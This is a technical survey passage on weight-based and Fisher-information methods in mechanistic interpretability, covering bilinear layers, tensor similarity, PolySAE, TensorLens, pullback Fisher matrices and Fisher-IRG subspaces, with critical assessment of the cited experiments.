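The third-order tensor B describes the layer exactly for every input. The formula for B is already a CP decomposition, with one rank-one term per neuron, so running CP on B could return the neurons, which rarely match single concepts.

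Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, instead choose an output direction u and ask which inputs affect it. Weighting the slices of B by the entries of u leaves a single matrix Q, and the output along u is xᵀQx. Since xᵀQx = xᵀQᵀx, one can replace Q with the symmetric matrix (Q + Qᵀ)/2 without changing any output. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λᵢ and orthogonal unit eigenvectors qᵢ, so

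xᵀQx = λ₁(q₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(q₂ᵀx)² + …

Each eigenvector is a direction in the input space. The layer squares the component of x along that direction, then adds the result to the output if λᵢ is positive or subtracts it if λᵢ is negative. The eigendecomposition requires no text and is exact until one drops the small eigenvalues.

Consider a layer with one neuron, where w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). It computes x₁x₂, a simple AND gate that needs both inputs. The symmetric matrix is Q = [[0, ½], [½, 0]], with eigenvalues ½ and −½ and eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The decomposition is

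x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

If x₁ and x₂ measure two meaningful features, the eigenvectors are their sum and difference, the same kind of mixture that PCA returns for "cat" and "car". By construction, eigenvectors don't interact with each other, so an interaction between two features can only appear as a pair of mixtures. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the eigenvectors may not each have a single meaning, and suggest replacing the orthogonality requirement with a sparse dictionary.

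### Experiments with eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues began with a small handwritten-digit classifier with one bilinear layer. They used the output for each digit as u and plotted the eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part of the digit. Very few eigenvalues matter, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors of separately trained models had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, so they do not depend much on the random initialization.

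The eigenvectors give clear pictures partly because Pearce and colleagues added noise to the classifier's training images. Without the noise, the eigenvectors picked out isolated pixels near the edge, which are a sign of overfitting. The method can therefore reveal overfitting without any test images. They also used these pixels to design a pattern by hand that makes the model misclassify digits.

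A task with a known answer provides a stronger test. In a public challenge, contestants had to work out the rule behind a classifier that labelled an image "true" if it resembled a secret picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector looked like the secret picture. The model squares the dot product of the image and this eigenvector, so the negative also counts as a match. They did not solve the original challenge this way, since its network was not bilinear.

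Pearce and colleagues also decomposed B without specifying output directions. They reshaped B into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then applied an ordinary singular value decomposition. In the digit classifier, the strongest output direction separated 1, 4 and 7, which have a prominent vertical line, from digits with a horizontal one, mainly 5. Directions found this way are orthogonal by convention, as in a Tucker decomposition, and they did not find them easier to interpret than the digits themselves.

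In a language model, later layers transform an MLP's output, so there are no ready-made output directions. Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of the MLPs and used the SAE features instead. In a 6-layer model trained on simple children's stories, one output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes words like "good" more likely. Its largest interactions are between input features for negation and negative sentiment. The two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are nearly equal and opposite, as in the AND gate. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Sentiment together with negation activates mainly the positive eigenvector.

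These two eigenvectors predict the output feature's strength with a correlation of 0.66, which rises to 0.76 on tokens where the feature is active. Pearce and colleagues picked this example by hand, but they also measured many features in three models of up to 335 million parameters. On tokens where a feature is active, the average correlation was about 0.65 with a single eigenvector, and most features had a correlation above 0.75 with two.

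These figures depend heavily on the SAE. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same layer of the largest model, each for a different length of time. Sixteen times as much training raised the average correlation obtained using two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although the normalised reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the simple structure depends on both the layer and a well-trained set of output directions. The method therefore still needs data in a deep model.

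### Tensor similarity

An analyst who keeps two eigenvectors out of hundreds needs to know how much of the layer's function is left. Comparing weights directly does not measure this, because different weights can compute the same function. Swapping W and V in the AND gate changes the list of weights from (1, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1, 0), and the cosine between the two lists is zero, but the layer still computes x₁x₂. Comparing outputs on a dataset would correctly show that the two versions match, but it misses any difference that does not appear on the dataset's inputs.

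Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define a similarity that avoids both problems for models built entirely from products and sums. It is the cosine between two functions f and g, averaged over Gaussian inputs:

sim(f, g) = E[f(x)ᵀg(x)] / √(E[‖f(x)‖²] E[‖g(x)‖²]).

One can calculate the averages from the weights without drawing any samples. For two quadratic outputs with symmetric matrices Q and R, for example,

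E[(xᵀQx)(xᵀRx)] = 2 tr(QR) + tr(Q) tr(R),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The similarity equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other, however the weights are arranged, so it is 1 for the AND gate and its swapped version.

Each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so a model with ten of them has degree 1,024, and no computer could store its full tensor. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid building the tensor by working through the network one layer at a time and keeping only a matrix of inner products from the previous layer.

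They tested the measure on checkpoints saved during training. One model learned to classify digits in photographs of house numbers, then trained on images of which 10% had a small black diamond and the label 9. It learned to label 96% of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. To see whether a measure detects this change, they calculated the average similarity between checkpoints from the same period, before or after the change, and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints from different periods. The gap was 0.09 for outputs on clean images, 0.15 for raw weights and 0.24 for tensor similarity. Restricting tensor similarity to the output for the digit 9 raised the gap to 0.43. Outputs on images with the diamond gave a larger gap, 0.62, but that test requires already knowing about the diamond.

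In a two-layer language model that used products instead of the usual attention function, tensor similarity divided 101 checkpoints into distinct stages. The other measures mostly separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The only independent evidence of the true stages was a rough measure of how well the model had learned short word sequences.

Gaussian inputs look nothing like the activations that text produces, so two models can behave identically on all realistic text and still get a low similarity. This is useful for finding hidden changes, but it could mislead someone who wants to know whether a few eigenvectors explain a model's behaviour on English. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues present the measure as a way to verify decompositions, but their experiments compare checkpoints and do not yet test that use.

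### Products of features in PolySAE

A standard SAE adds up its features' directions, so the "coffee" direction is the same whether or not "star" is active. Koromilas and colleagues argue that this cannot represent "Starbucks" as a combination of the two. Their PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds products of scores to the decoder:

ĥ = b + Af + λ₂ C((Uᵀf) ⊙ (Uᵀf)) + a similar term with three factors.

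The quadratic term is a bilinear layer with W = V, applied to the feature scores. Each pair of active features adds its own vector to the reconstruction. These vectors are built from a small shared set of interaction directions, typically 64, to avoid storing a separate vector for every pair. This adds about 3% to the parameters for GPT-2 Small.

Across four models and three types of SAE, the products raised the average F1 score of single-feature classifiers by about 8 points, with similar reconstruction error. The gain ranged from less than 1 point for one SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the largest model, to 12 points for some other SAEs. The classifiers use only the encoder's scores, so the products can help them only by changing which features the SAE learns.

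The evidence that the products themselves are meaningful is weaker. Interaction strength hardly correlates with how often two features occur together (0.06). This rules out co-occurrence, the simplest alternative explanation, but random interactions would also show almost no correlation. GPT-4o-mini gave a score above 0.9 to 12% of the 70,000 pairs it judged, but there was no control group of random pairs. Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 Small towards combined concepts more reliably than with a standard SAE, but they did this by adding the two features' ordinary directions, without using the interaction vectors.

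### Models with gates and softmax attention

The main objection to weight-based methods is that the exact formulas for B and for tensor similarity apply only to models built entirely from products and sums. Most deployed models also have a gate σ in their MLPs, a softmax in their attention modules, and normalisation that divides by the length of the activation. To get around this, one can train a different kind of model, convert an existing one, or approximate it.

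Training with bilinear MLPs from the start seems to raise the loss only slightly, at least at small scale. Pearce and colleagues compared 6-layer models and found a loss of 1.337 for the bilinear version and 1.321 for SwiGLU, the gate used in many current models. SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the same loss. When they matched training time instead, the difference almost vanished (1.337 and 1.336), because the bilinear layer is faster to compute. Their largest models trained from scratch had 335 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

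Pearce and colleagues also converted an already trained model, TinyLlama-1.1B. Its gate is z · sigmoid(βz) with β = 1, which becomes the linear function z/2 when β reaches 0. They lowered β gradually over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million, a small total compared with the 3 trillion tokens of the original training. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than after the same amount of ordinary training, or roughly 5% higher perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking. However, the converted model has different weights, so a circuit found in it may not exist in the original. Nobody seems to have checked whether the two models compute their outputs in similar ways.

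The conversion keeps the softmax, so it allows exact analysis of single MLPs but not of the whole model. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues replace the softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns, which makes each attention module a polynomial of degree 5. They cite reports that such transformers perform comparably to ordinary ones, but their own language experiment uses only two layers. They accept that developers will have no reason to adopt these models if they perform worse than ordinary ones, but argue that the models would still be useful for testing interpretability methods.

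Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, leave the model unchanged and write its computation on one particular input as a tensor. They run the model and then hold fixed its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the ratio σ(z)/z for every neuron. With these numbers fixed, everything that remains is linear, apart from constant bias terms, and the output at position i is

T(i, 1)x₁ + T(i, 2)x₂ + …,

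where x_j is the input vector at position j and each T(i, j) is a d × d matrix. Together these matrices form a fourth-order tensor that shows how every input coordinate contributes to every output coordinate. Each new input gives a new tensor, so T describes one computation, whereas B describes a layer for all inputs.

To test T, Atad and colleagues used it to rank the tokens in a text by importance, then hid the most important ones and measured how much the final activations changed. On BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, their ranking scored 0.158, while all the methods based on attention matrices scored below 0.09. On models that predict the next token, it came first or second, but the differences were less clear. In Pythia-1B, they averaged T over three examples of a relation, such as occupations and workplaces, and used the average to predict the model's answers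 for new cases. On most relations, these predictions matched the model's answers more often than those of an earlier linear method.

For 128 tokens in a model as wide as GPT-2 Small, the tensor T has 9.7 billion entries, or about 39 gigabytes. Even with a method that saves memory, Atad and colleagues used models no larger than a billion parameters. They do not decompose T into components, so it traces the influence of tokens but does not by itself supply directions to interpret.

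T also gives the right output for the recorded input but generally the wrong slope around it. If a neuron computes z² and z is 3, the ratio of output to input is fixed at 3, and the linear version 3z correctly gives 9. But its slope is 3, while the true slope is 6, because the ratio itself changes with z. Predicting how a small step along a direction changes the model's output requires the model's derivative.

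## How Fisher information measures the importance of a direction

ICA and most tensor methods look for directions in the activations or the weights. Fisher-information methods start from the model's output, so they need to measure how much a small step along a direction changes the next-token distribution p.

The usual measure of change between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

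KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. For example, a model might give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each. The divergence from this distribution to the new one is 0.02 nats if the probabilities change to 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.51 nats if they change to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence generally depends on which distribution comes first, but the order makes almost no difference when the distributions are very similar.

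### The Fisher matrix at the last layer

Let h be the activation after the last layer and wᵢ the row of W_U for token i. The softmax formula then becomes

log pᵢ = wᵢᵀh − A(h), with A(h) = log Σⱼ exp(wⱼᵀh).

The Fisher information matrix with respect to h is the average, over tokens drawn from p, of gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient of log pᵢ. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives its form in two steps. Differentiating log pᵢ gives gᵢ = wᵢ − w̄, where w̄ = Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ is the average row. Substituting this into the definition gives

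H = Σᵢ pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)(wᵢ − w̄)ᵀ = W_Uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W_U.

So H is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, with each row weighted by its token's probability.

To connect H with KL divergence, suppose that a step δ changes the distribution from p to p′. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, start from an exact formula:

KL(p‖p′) = A(h + δ) − A(h) − ∇A(h)ᵀδ.

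The right-hand side is the gap between the function A and its tangent at h. The gradient of A is w̄ and its matrix of second derivatives is H, so a Taylor expansion gives

KL(p‖p′) ≈ ½δᵀHδ,

with an error that shrinks like the cube of the step's length. The same link between Fisher information and KL divergence holds for the parameters of a model, which is where machine-learning researchers more often use it.

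A step δ changes the score of token i by wᵢᵀδ. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that δᵀHδ is the variance of these changes when one draws tokens from p. If all scores rise by the same amount, the variance is zero and the distribution stays the same. A step has a large effect if it raises the scores of some likely tokens relative to other likely tokens.

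### An example with three tokens

Suppose that a model has two-dimensional activations and three tokens, with unembedding rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and that p = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). Then

H = [[0.2475, −0.2025], [−0.2025, 0.2475]].

Its eigenvectors are (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.45, and (1, 1), with eigenvalue 0.045. The table shows what a step of length 0.1 does in each direction.

| Direction | Eigenvalue | Predicted KL | Actual KL | New probabilities |
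|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.45 | 0.00225 | 0.00225 | 0.482, 0.418, 0.100 |
| (1, 1) | 0.045 | 0.000225 | 0.000221 | 0.453, 0.453, 0.094 |

The steps are equally long, but the first has ten times the effect because it moves probability between the two likely tokens. The second raises both of their scores together, so it can only take probability from the third token, which had little.

### The pullback Fisher matrix

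Most interpretability work concerns earlier layers, where a step has to pass through the rest of the model before it reaches the output. Let J be the Jacobian from an earlier layer to the last one, meaning the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the earlier activation. J includes the final normalisation if the model has one. A small step δ at the earlier layer changes the final activation by about Jδ. Substituting this into the formula for the last layer gives

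KL(p‖p′) ≈ ½(Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) = ½δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

G is the pullback Fisher matrix. The layers in between are nonlinear, but their curvature affects the KL divergence only at third order in δ, because the divergence has zero slope at δ = 0.

Later layers can reverse the order of importance. Suppose the three-token example has one more layer between the activation and the output, with Jacobian J = [[3, 2], [2, 3]]. This layer leaves a step along (1, −1) unchanged and stretches one along (1, 1) fivefold. The eigenvalue of G along (1, −1) is still 0.45, but along (1, 1) it is now 25 × 0.045 = 1.125, so (1, 1) becomes the more important direction.

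The idea of carrying a Fisher matrix back through a network came from work on other generative models. *Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues, 2021) used it to measure distances in the latent space from which such a model generates its outputs. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) applied it to the hidden states of language models to measure how sensitive the predictions are. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derived G for the intermediate layers of a transformer, measured it in three models, and based a steering method on it.

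### Computing G in large models

For GPT-2 Small, J has 768 × 768 entries, and one can compute both J and G in full. In a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096-dimensional activations, J alone would take thousands of passes through the later layers for every context. Wang and colleagues therefore never build either matrix. They compute only products Gv for chosen vectors v, in three steps:

1. Find x = Jv by running the later layers on h + εv and h − εv, with ε = 10⁻⁴, and dividing the difference between the results by 2ε.
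2. Multiply by H, which requires only the score changes s = W_U x, since Hx = W_Uᵀ(p ⊙ (s − pᵀs)).
3. Multiply by Jᵀ using backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training.

The first step is to compute a Jacobian-vector product. Automatic differentiation can also do this, without the approximation error, but Wang and colleagues found that it conflicts with the optimised code that large models use.

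To find the leading eigenvectors, the method first multiplies G by 70 random vectors. Multiplication by G stretches each vector most along the top eigenvectors, so the 70 results nearly span the most important subspace. Restricting G to their span gives a 70 × 70 matrix that is easy to diagonalise, and the method keeps its top 50 eigenvectors. This takes 140 products with G per context, or 280 partial forward passes and 140 partial backward passes.

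They also save work in the second step by keeping only the 1,000 most likely tokens. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) uses a similar shortcut. A token contributes to H in proportion to its probability, so dropping unlikely tokens does little harm, but how many must be kept depends on the text. Wang and colleagues report that 1,000 tokens account for almost all of the matrix's weight in their contexts. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) studies the spectrum of H in contexts where the 512 most likely tokens held 90% of the probability on average and never reached 99%. A calculation with the full vocabulary gave the same pattern for the eigenvalues ranked 2 to 80, so the missing tokens seem to matter mainly for smaller eigenvalues.

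Picozzi also tested the formula ½δᵀGδ against real changes in output by changing activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of actual to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The formula had no adjustable constant. Since calculus guarantees agreement for small enough steps, the result mainly confirms that G can be computed accurately in real models, and that some steps are small enough for the formula to hold but large enough to have a measurable effect.

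### How unevenly directions matter

If every direction mattered equally, all the eigenvalues of G would be the same. Wang and colleagues use the effective rank to measure how far a matrix's eigenvalues are from equal. They divide each eigenvalue by the total, calculate the entropy of these fractions, and take the exponential. The effective rank is d if all the eigenvalues are equal and 1 if only one is non-zero. For H in the three-token example, it is 1.36 out of 2. The table gives the median for each layer they measured.

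| Model | Layer | Effective rank | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 4.25 | 0.10% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 5.63 | 0.14% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 4.45 | 0.11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 3.15 | 0.08% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 4.54 | 0.11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 6.07 | 0.15% |

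In any one context, then, a small fraction of the directions accounts for most of the possible change in the next token. But the contrast between GPT-2 Small and the larger models is probably exaggerated. For the 8-billion-parameter models, Wang and colleagues calculated the effective rank from only the top 50 eigenvalues, so it could not have exceeded 50. The same procedure would also have given less than 50 for layers 9 and 11 of GPT-2 Small. Leaving out a long tail of small eigenvalues can greatly lower the effective rank. If five equal eigenvalues make up 90% of the total and 4,000 small ones share the rest, the effective rank is about 13 when calculated from all the eigenvalues and about 5 when calculated from the top 50.

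The choice of contexts also lowers the figures. Wang and colleagues studied verb forms and kept only contexts where the three most likely next tokens were all forms they were studying, with a combined probability of at least 0.7. When so few tokens are plausible, H can have only a few large eigenvalues. Picozzi measured H on ordinary text and found that the eigenvalues fall more gradually, with the eigenvalue of rank i roughly proportional to 1/i between ranks 2 and 80. The top five eigenvalues made up 55% of the total.

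Much of this decline comes from the token probabilities. H is a sum of one term per token, each of size pᵢ‖wᵢ − w̄‖². Picozzi standardised the unembedding rows, sorted these sizes, and used them directly as predictions of the eigenvalues. In nine models, the predictions for ranks 8 to 32 were typically off by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.23. An uneven spectrum is therefore largely to be expected in any model that assigns high probability to a few tokens and low probability to thousands.

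The effective rank can be low in each context even if different directions matter in different contexts. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) averaged over prompts at the middle layer of ten models. The top 128 directions held 53–58% of the total in the GPT-2 models and over 99% in Mistral-7B and two models with about 14 billion parameters. However, the figures for the large models rest on only 200 prompts each. A matrix built from 200 gradients has at most 200 non-zero eigenvalues, so the top 128 would hold 64% even if all the gradients were orthogonal and equally long. When Bell split the prompts in half, the two halves gave different subspaces. Bell also used the gradient for the actual next token, whereas the exact Fisher matrix averages over the model's predicted distribution over next tokens. Bell's method gives the empirical Fisher matrix, which *Limitations of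 the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) distinguishes from the exact one.

### Changing the activation coordinates

Euclidean distance between activations is a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Mabrok points out that two activations can be close together and produce very different predictions, or far apart and produce similar ones. Euclidean distance also depends on the coordinates. Under Elhage and colleagues' change of coordinates by an invertible matrix M, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, a step δ becomes Mδ and the Jacobian becomes JM⁻¹, so

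G′ = M⁻ᵀGM⁻¹ and (Mδ)ᵀG′(Mδ) = δᵀGδ.

Changing coordinates generally changes the step's length but not its predicted effect. If M stretches the first axis tenfold, the step (1, 0) becomes (10, 0), but its effect on the model is the same.

The eigenvalues of G, by contrast, depend on the coordinates. The top eigenvector is the step of Euclidean length one with the largest effect, and a change of coordinates can change Euclidean length. If G is invertible, choosing M = G^(1/2) even turns G′ into the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all equal. The effective ranks in the table therefore describe G in the coordinates that training happened to produce. Only the ordinary rank and the set of directions with no effect are independent of the coordinates. Ranking the other directions independently of the coordinates requires comparing G with a second matrix that transforms in the same way, such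 as the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix.

Because G is nearly singular, researchers usually add a small multiple of the identity before inverting it, which can also make the result depend on coordinates again. Picozzi tested this on Pythia-410M by calculating a steering direction in several coordinate systems and converting it back to the original one. The direction changed by a median of 123% of its length when the identity was added afresh in each system, but stayed the same to within rounding error when the identity was transformed along with G.

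Fisher information also has a theoretical justification as a measure of distance between outputs. Suppose we split a token into a red version and a blue version and always choose between them by flipping a coin. This adds no information about the text, so it should not change the distance between two predictions. Chentsov's theorem states that, up to a constant factor, Fisher information gives the only measure of small distances between probability distributions that stays the same under every split of this kind. However, the theorem treats tokens as unrelated symbols. Moving probability from "big" to "large" counts as much as moving the same amount from "big" to "small", although a reader would care far more about the second change.

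### Agreement between models

Two models trained separately have different activation coordinates, so one can't compare their activations entry by entry. Picozzi compared the distances between contexts instead. Each model read 200 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, and Picozzi calculated the distance between every pair of its next-token distributions pⁱ and pʲ:

d(i, j) = 2 arccos Σ_a √(pⁱ_a pʲ_a).

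This distance is the sum of many small Fisher steps. The rank correlation between two models' lists of distances shows whether the same contexts are similar in both models. The models do not need to share a vocabulary or an architecture.

The comparison covered ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including some that are not transformers. The average correlation was 0.88 for output distances, 0.62 for cosine distances between activations in the middle layer, and 0.61 for those in the last layer. To check whether the different vocabularies affected the result, Picozzi also converted the predictions of eight models to probabilities for the next byte of text. For these eight models, the correlation was 0.90 before the conversion and 0.91 after it.

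High agreement between outputs is expected, because all the models learned to predict similar text, and two perfect predictors would agree completely. The correlation of 0.62 may also understate how much the activations have in common, because cosines depend on the coordinates. Whitening the activations first would remove this dependence. More importantly for interpretability, the comparison concerns distances between predictions, so it does not test whether the models use corresponding directions to produce those predictions.

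### Limits of the Fisher matrix

G changes with the context because p and J do. If p in the three-token example changes to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the largest eigenvalue of H falls from 0.45 to 0.026, and its eigenvector changes from (1, −1) to about (1, −0.62). When the model is confident, small steps in any direction hardly change its output. Averaging G over many contexts gives a single matrix for a layer, but a direction that matters a lot in one context out of a thousand will almost disappear from the average.

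The formula also becomes inaccurate for larger steps. In the original example, it predicts a divergence of 0.09 nats for a step of length 2 along (1, 1), whether forwards or backwards. The actual values are 0.063 forwards and 0.130 backwards. The error can be worse when the model is confident, since a large step can make an unlikely token likely. From p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), a step of length 4 that lowers the first token's score has a predicted effect of 0.16 nats but an actual effect of 0.65. Zhang therefore requires every token's probability to be above zero, and the error bounds depend on how far above zero the probabilities are. Picozzi saw a similar decline in accuracy in real models when predicting how much less a Fisher-based step would disturb the output than an ordinary one. The ratio of measured to predicted advantage averaged 0.918 for small interventions and 0.755 for interventions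 ten times as large.

So far, G has covered only the next token. A direction that stores the rhyme for the end of a line might have almost no effect on the next word and a large one eight words later. One can include later tokens by adding up their contributions. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each position, so the matrix for a longer text is the average, over continuations sampled from the model, of

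J₁ᵀH₁J₁ + J₂ᵀH₂J₂ + …,

where J_t measures how the original activation affects the final activation at position t. This requires sampling many continuations and calculating a Jacobian for every position in them.

Entesari and colleagues study a simpler case, adding a separate vector to the final activation at each position. They average H over texts sampled from the unmodified model and keep that average fixed while they adjust the vectors. They prove that this method gives the correct gradient of the whole-text divergence, up to an error that grows with the square of the vectors' size. The proof applies to texts of a fixed length and does not guarantee accuracy for large vectors.

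Finally, a direction's effect on the output does not show what the direction means. Picozzi used G to predict how much removing individual SAE features from Pythia-410M would change the model's output. Over 303 removals, the rank correlation between predicted and actual KL divergence was 0.997, compared with 0.896 for the simpler method of using the feature's activation strength. G is therefore excellent for scoring directions that another method has already found, but a high score does not make a feature easier to name.

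The eigenvectors of G are not necessarily meaningful directions either. Like principal components, they are orthogonal by construction, so each can mix several features. G also does not measure how activations vary, so an eigenvector can have a large eigenvalue because the model is sensitive to changes along it, even if no text ever causes such changes.

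## Finding and using subspaces with Fisher information

The pullback Fisher matrix G can score any direction once we have chosen it. The simplest way to find directions is to average G over many contexts and take the top eigenvectors of the average, which are the orthogonal directions with the largest average effect on the output.

### Why the top eigenvectors mix concepts

Suppose that a small step δ affects the output only through two numbers. One is q₁ᵀδ, which controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and the other is q₂ᵀδ, which controls its tense. If the output is equally sensitive to both, then

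G = q₁q₁ᵀ + q₂q₂ᵀ.

The eigenvectors are mixtures for the same reason as in the "cat" and "car" example, where the covariance matrix had the same form. If q₁ and q₂ are unit vectors with a positive cosine, the top eigenvector points along q₁ + q₂, and a step along it changes both number and tense. Averaging over more contexts does not separate the two directions, because the average is still a weighted sum of the same two terms.

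Mixing does no harm when the aim is only to find out what a prediction depends on. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use the top eigenvector of the output Fisher matrix H for attribution, which means finding the earlier tokens in a text that most influence a prediction. Let J_t be the Jacobian from the input embedding of token t to the final activation. A small random change to that embedding changes the output by an average KL divergence proportional to

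λ₁‖u₁ᵀJ_t‖² + λ₂‖u₂ᵀJ_t‖² + …,

where λᵢ and uᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of H. Their method, Fisher Scope, keeps only ‖u₁ᵀJ_t‖. One backward pass gives this number for every token in the text, because u₁ᵀJ_t is the gradient of the single number u₁ᵀh, where h is the final activation. Using 256 eigenvectors takes 256 passes and improved the results only marginally.

To test the method, they replaced the most influential 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log probability of the correct next token fell. They tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on a word-prediction task and a translation task. Fisher Scope had a better average score than both established gradient methods in 11 of the 12 model-task combinations. The margins were only 0.02 to 0.11, on scores between 0.8 and 1.8, but Fisher Scope doesn't require the correct token as an input, as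 the other two methods do. It identifies influential tokens rather than concepts, because u₁ changes with every context.

### Fisher-IRG

A contrast between two sets of inputs can separate what a single average mixes. *Fisher-IRG*, a September 2026 paper by Tanvir and Zhong, contrasts sentences that keep a meaning with sentences that change it. The method has four steps:

1. Take a sentence, such as one about a city council approving a new library. Write 10 paraphrases of it and 64 variants with a different meaning, for example one in which the council rejects the library.
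2. Run the model on each variant. At a chosen layer, compute the Fisher matrix for a step that shifts the activations of all the variant's tokens by the same vector. The matrix measures the effect on the token that comes after the sentence.
3. Average these matrices over the paraphrases to get G_keep, and over the other variants to get G_change.
4. Find the directions v with the largest values of

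vᵀG_change v / vᵀ(G_keep + εI)v.

These directions solve the generalised eigenproblem G_change v = λ(G_keep + εI)v, where the small number ε keeps the denominator above zero. Tanvir and Zhong usually take the subspace spanned by the top 16 directions as the result. They compute a separate subspace for each sentence.

The verb example shows how a contrast can help. Let G_keep be q₁q₁ᵀ + q₂q₂ᵀ as before, and suppose that number matters four times as much in the other set, so that G_change = 4q₁q₁ᵀ + q₂q₂ᵀ. With x = q₁ᵀv and y = q₂ᵀv, and ignoring ε, the ratio is

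(4x² + y²)/(x² + y²).

The ratio's maximum is 4, at y = 0, so the best direction changes number without changing tense, whatever the angle between q₁ and q₂. The ratio also doesn't depend on the activation coordinates, except through ε. Jennrich's method similarly separates components by using two matrices in which the components' strengths have different ratios.

However, the ratio compares how sensitive the model is in the two sets of sentences, not how the sets differ in meaning. If the model is equally sensitive to grammatical number in both sets, the direction for number has a ratio of 1, even if every sentence in one set is singular and every sentence in the other is plural. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the selected directions carry the changed meaning.

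The small number of paraphrases is another concern. In the reproducibility tests, Tanvir and Zhong used the eight most likely next tokens per sentence, so ten paraphrases give G_keep a rank of at most 80, in a space with thousands of dimensions. In all the remaining directions, the denominator is just ε, which they set to a thousandth of the average diagonal entry of G_keep. A direction can score highly simply because the ten paraphrases did not test it, so only results on variants not used to find the subspace count as evidence.

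### Tests of the Fisher-IRG subspaces

Tanvir and Zhong applied the method to 1,800 sentences and seven language models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They also tested three vision models. Their main baseline solves the same eigenproblem but replaces the Fisher matrices with covariance matrices, which describe how the activations move between the original sentence and its variants.

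The first test measures selectivity. It replaces the part of the original sentence's activation that lies in the subspace with the same part of a held-out variant's activation, then records the KL divergence in the output. Selectivity is the logarithm of the ratio of the divergence for a variant with a new meaning to the divergence for a paraphrase. Across models, Fisher-IRG beat the covariance baseline by between 0.170 (Gemma) and 0.368 (Qwen2.5), which means the ratio was typically 19% to 44% higher. The gain was positive at all five depths in every model. Some gain is expected, because the test measures changes in the output and only Fisher-IRG uses the output to choose its directions.

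A retrieval test shows that the covariance baseline is also weak. For each sentence, the task was to use cosine distance within the subspace to pick out a held-out paraphrase against five variants with a different meaning. The table gives the average over the seven models.

| Representation | Paraphrase ranked first |
|---|---|
| Full activation | 87.3% |
| Fisher-IRG, 16 dimensions | 88.5% |
| Contrastive PCA, 16 dimensions | 84.1% |
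| PCA, 16 dimensions | 82.9% |
| Random, 16 dimensions | 80.3% |
| Covariance baseline, 16 dimensions | 79.1% |

The covariance baseline did worse than a random subspace, so beating it is weak evidence for Fisher-IRG. Fisher-IRG's small lead over the full activation is better evidence, because Fisher-IRG uses only 16 numbers and the full activation has thousands.

To test reproducibility, they resampled the variants and compared the resulting subspaces. Fisher-IRG's subspaces were closer together than the baseline's in 58 of 63 settings, but the distances were only 2% to 5% smaller on average. The overlap between two Fisher-IRG subspaces, measured by an average cosine, was 0.57 to 0.75, while corresponding individual eigenvectors had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.39. It is therefore safer to interpret the subspace as a whole than its separate axes. The exact level of agreement is uncertain because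 the published figures seem inconsistent. For Mistral with 16 dimensions, an average cosine of 0.62 would normally imply a distance of at least 3.5, but the reported distances are 2.4 to 2.6.

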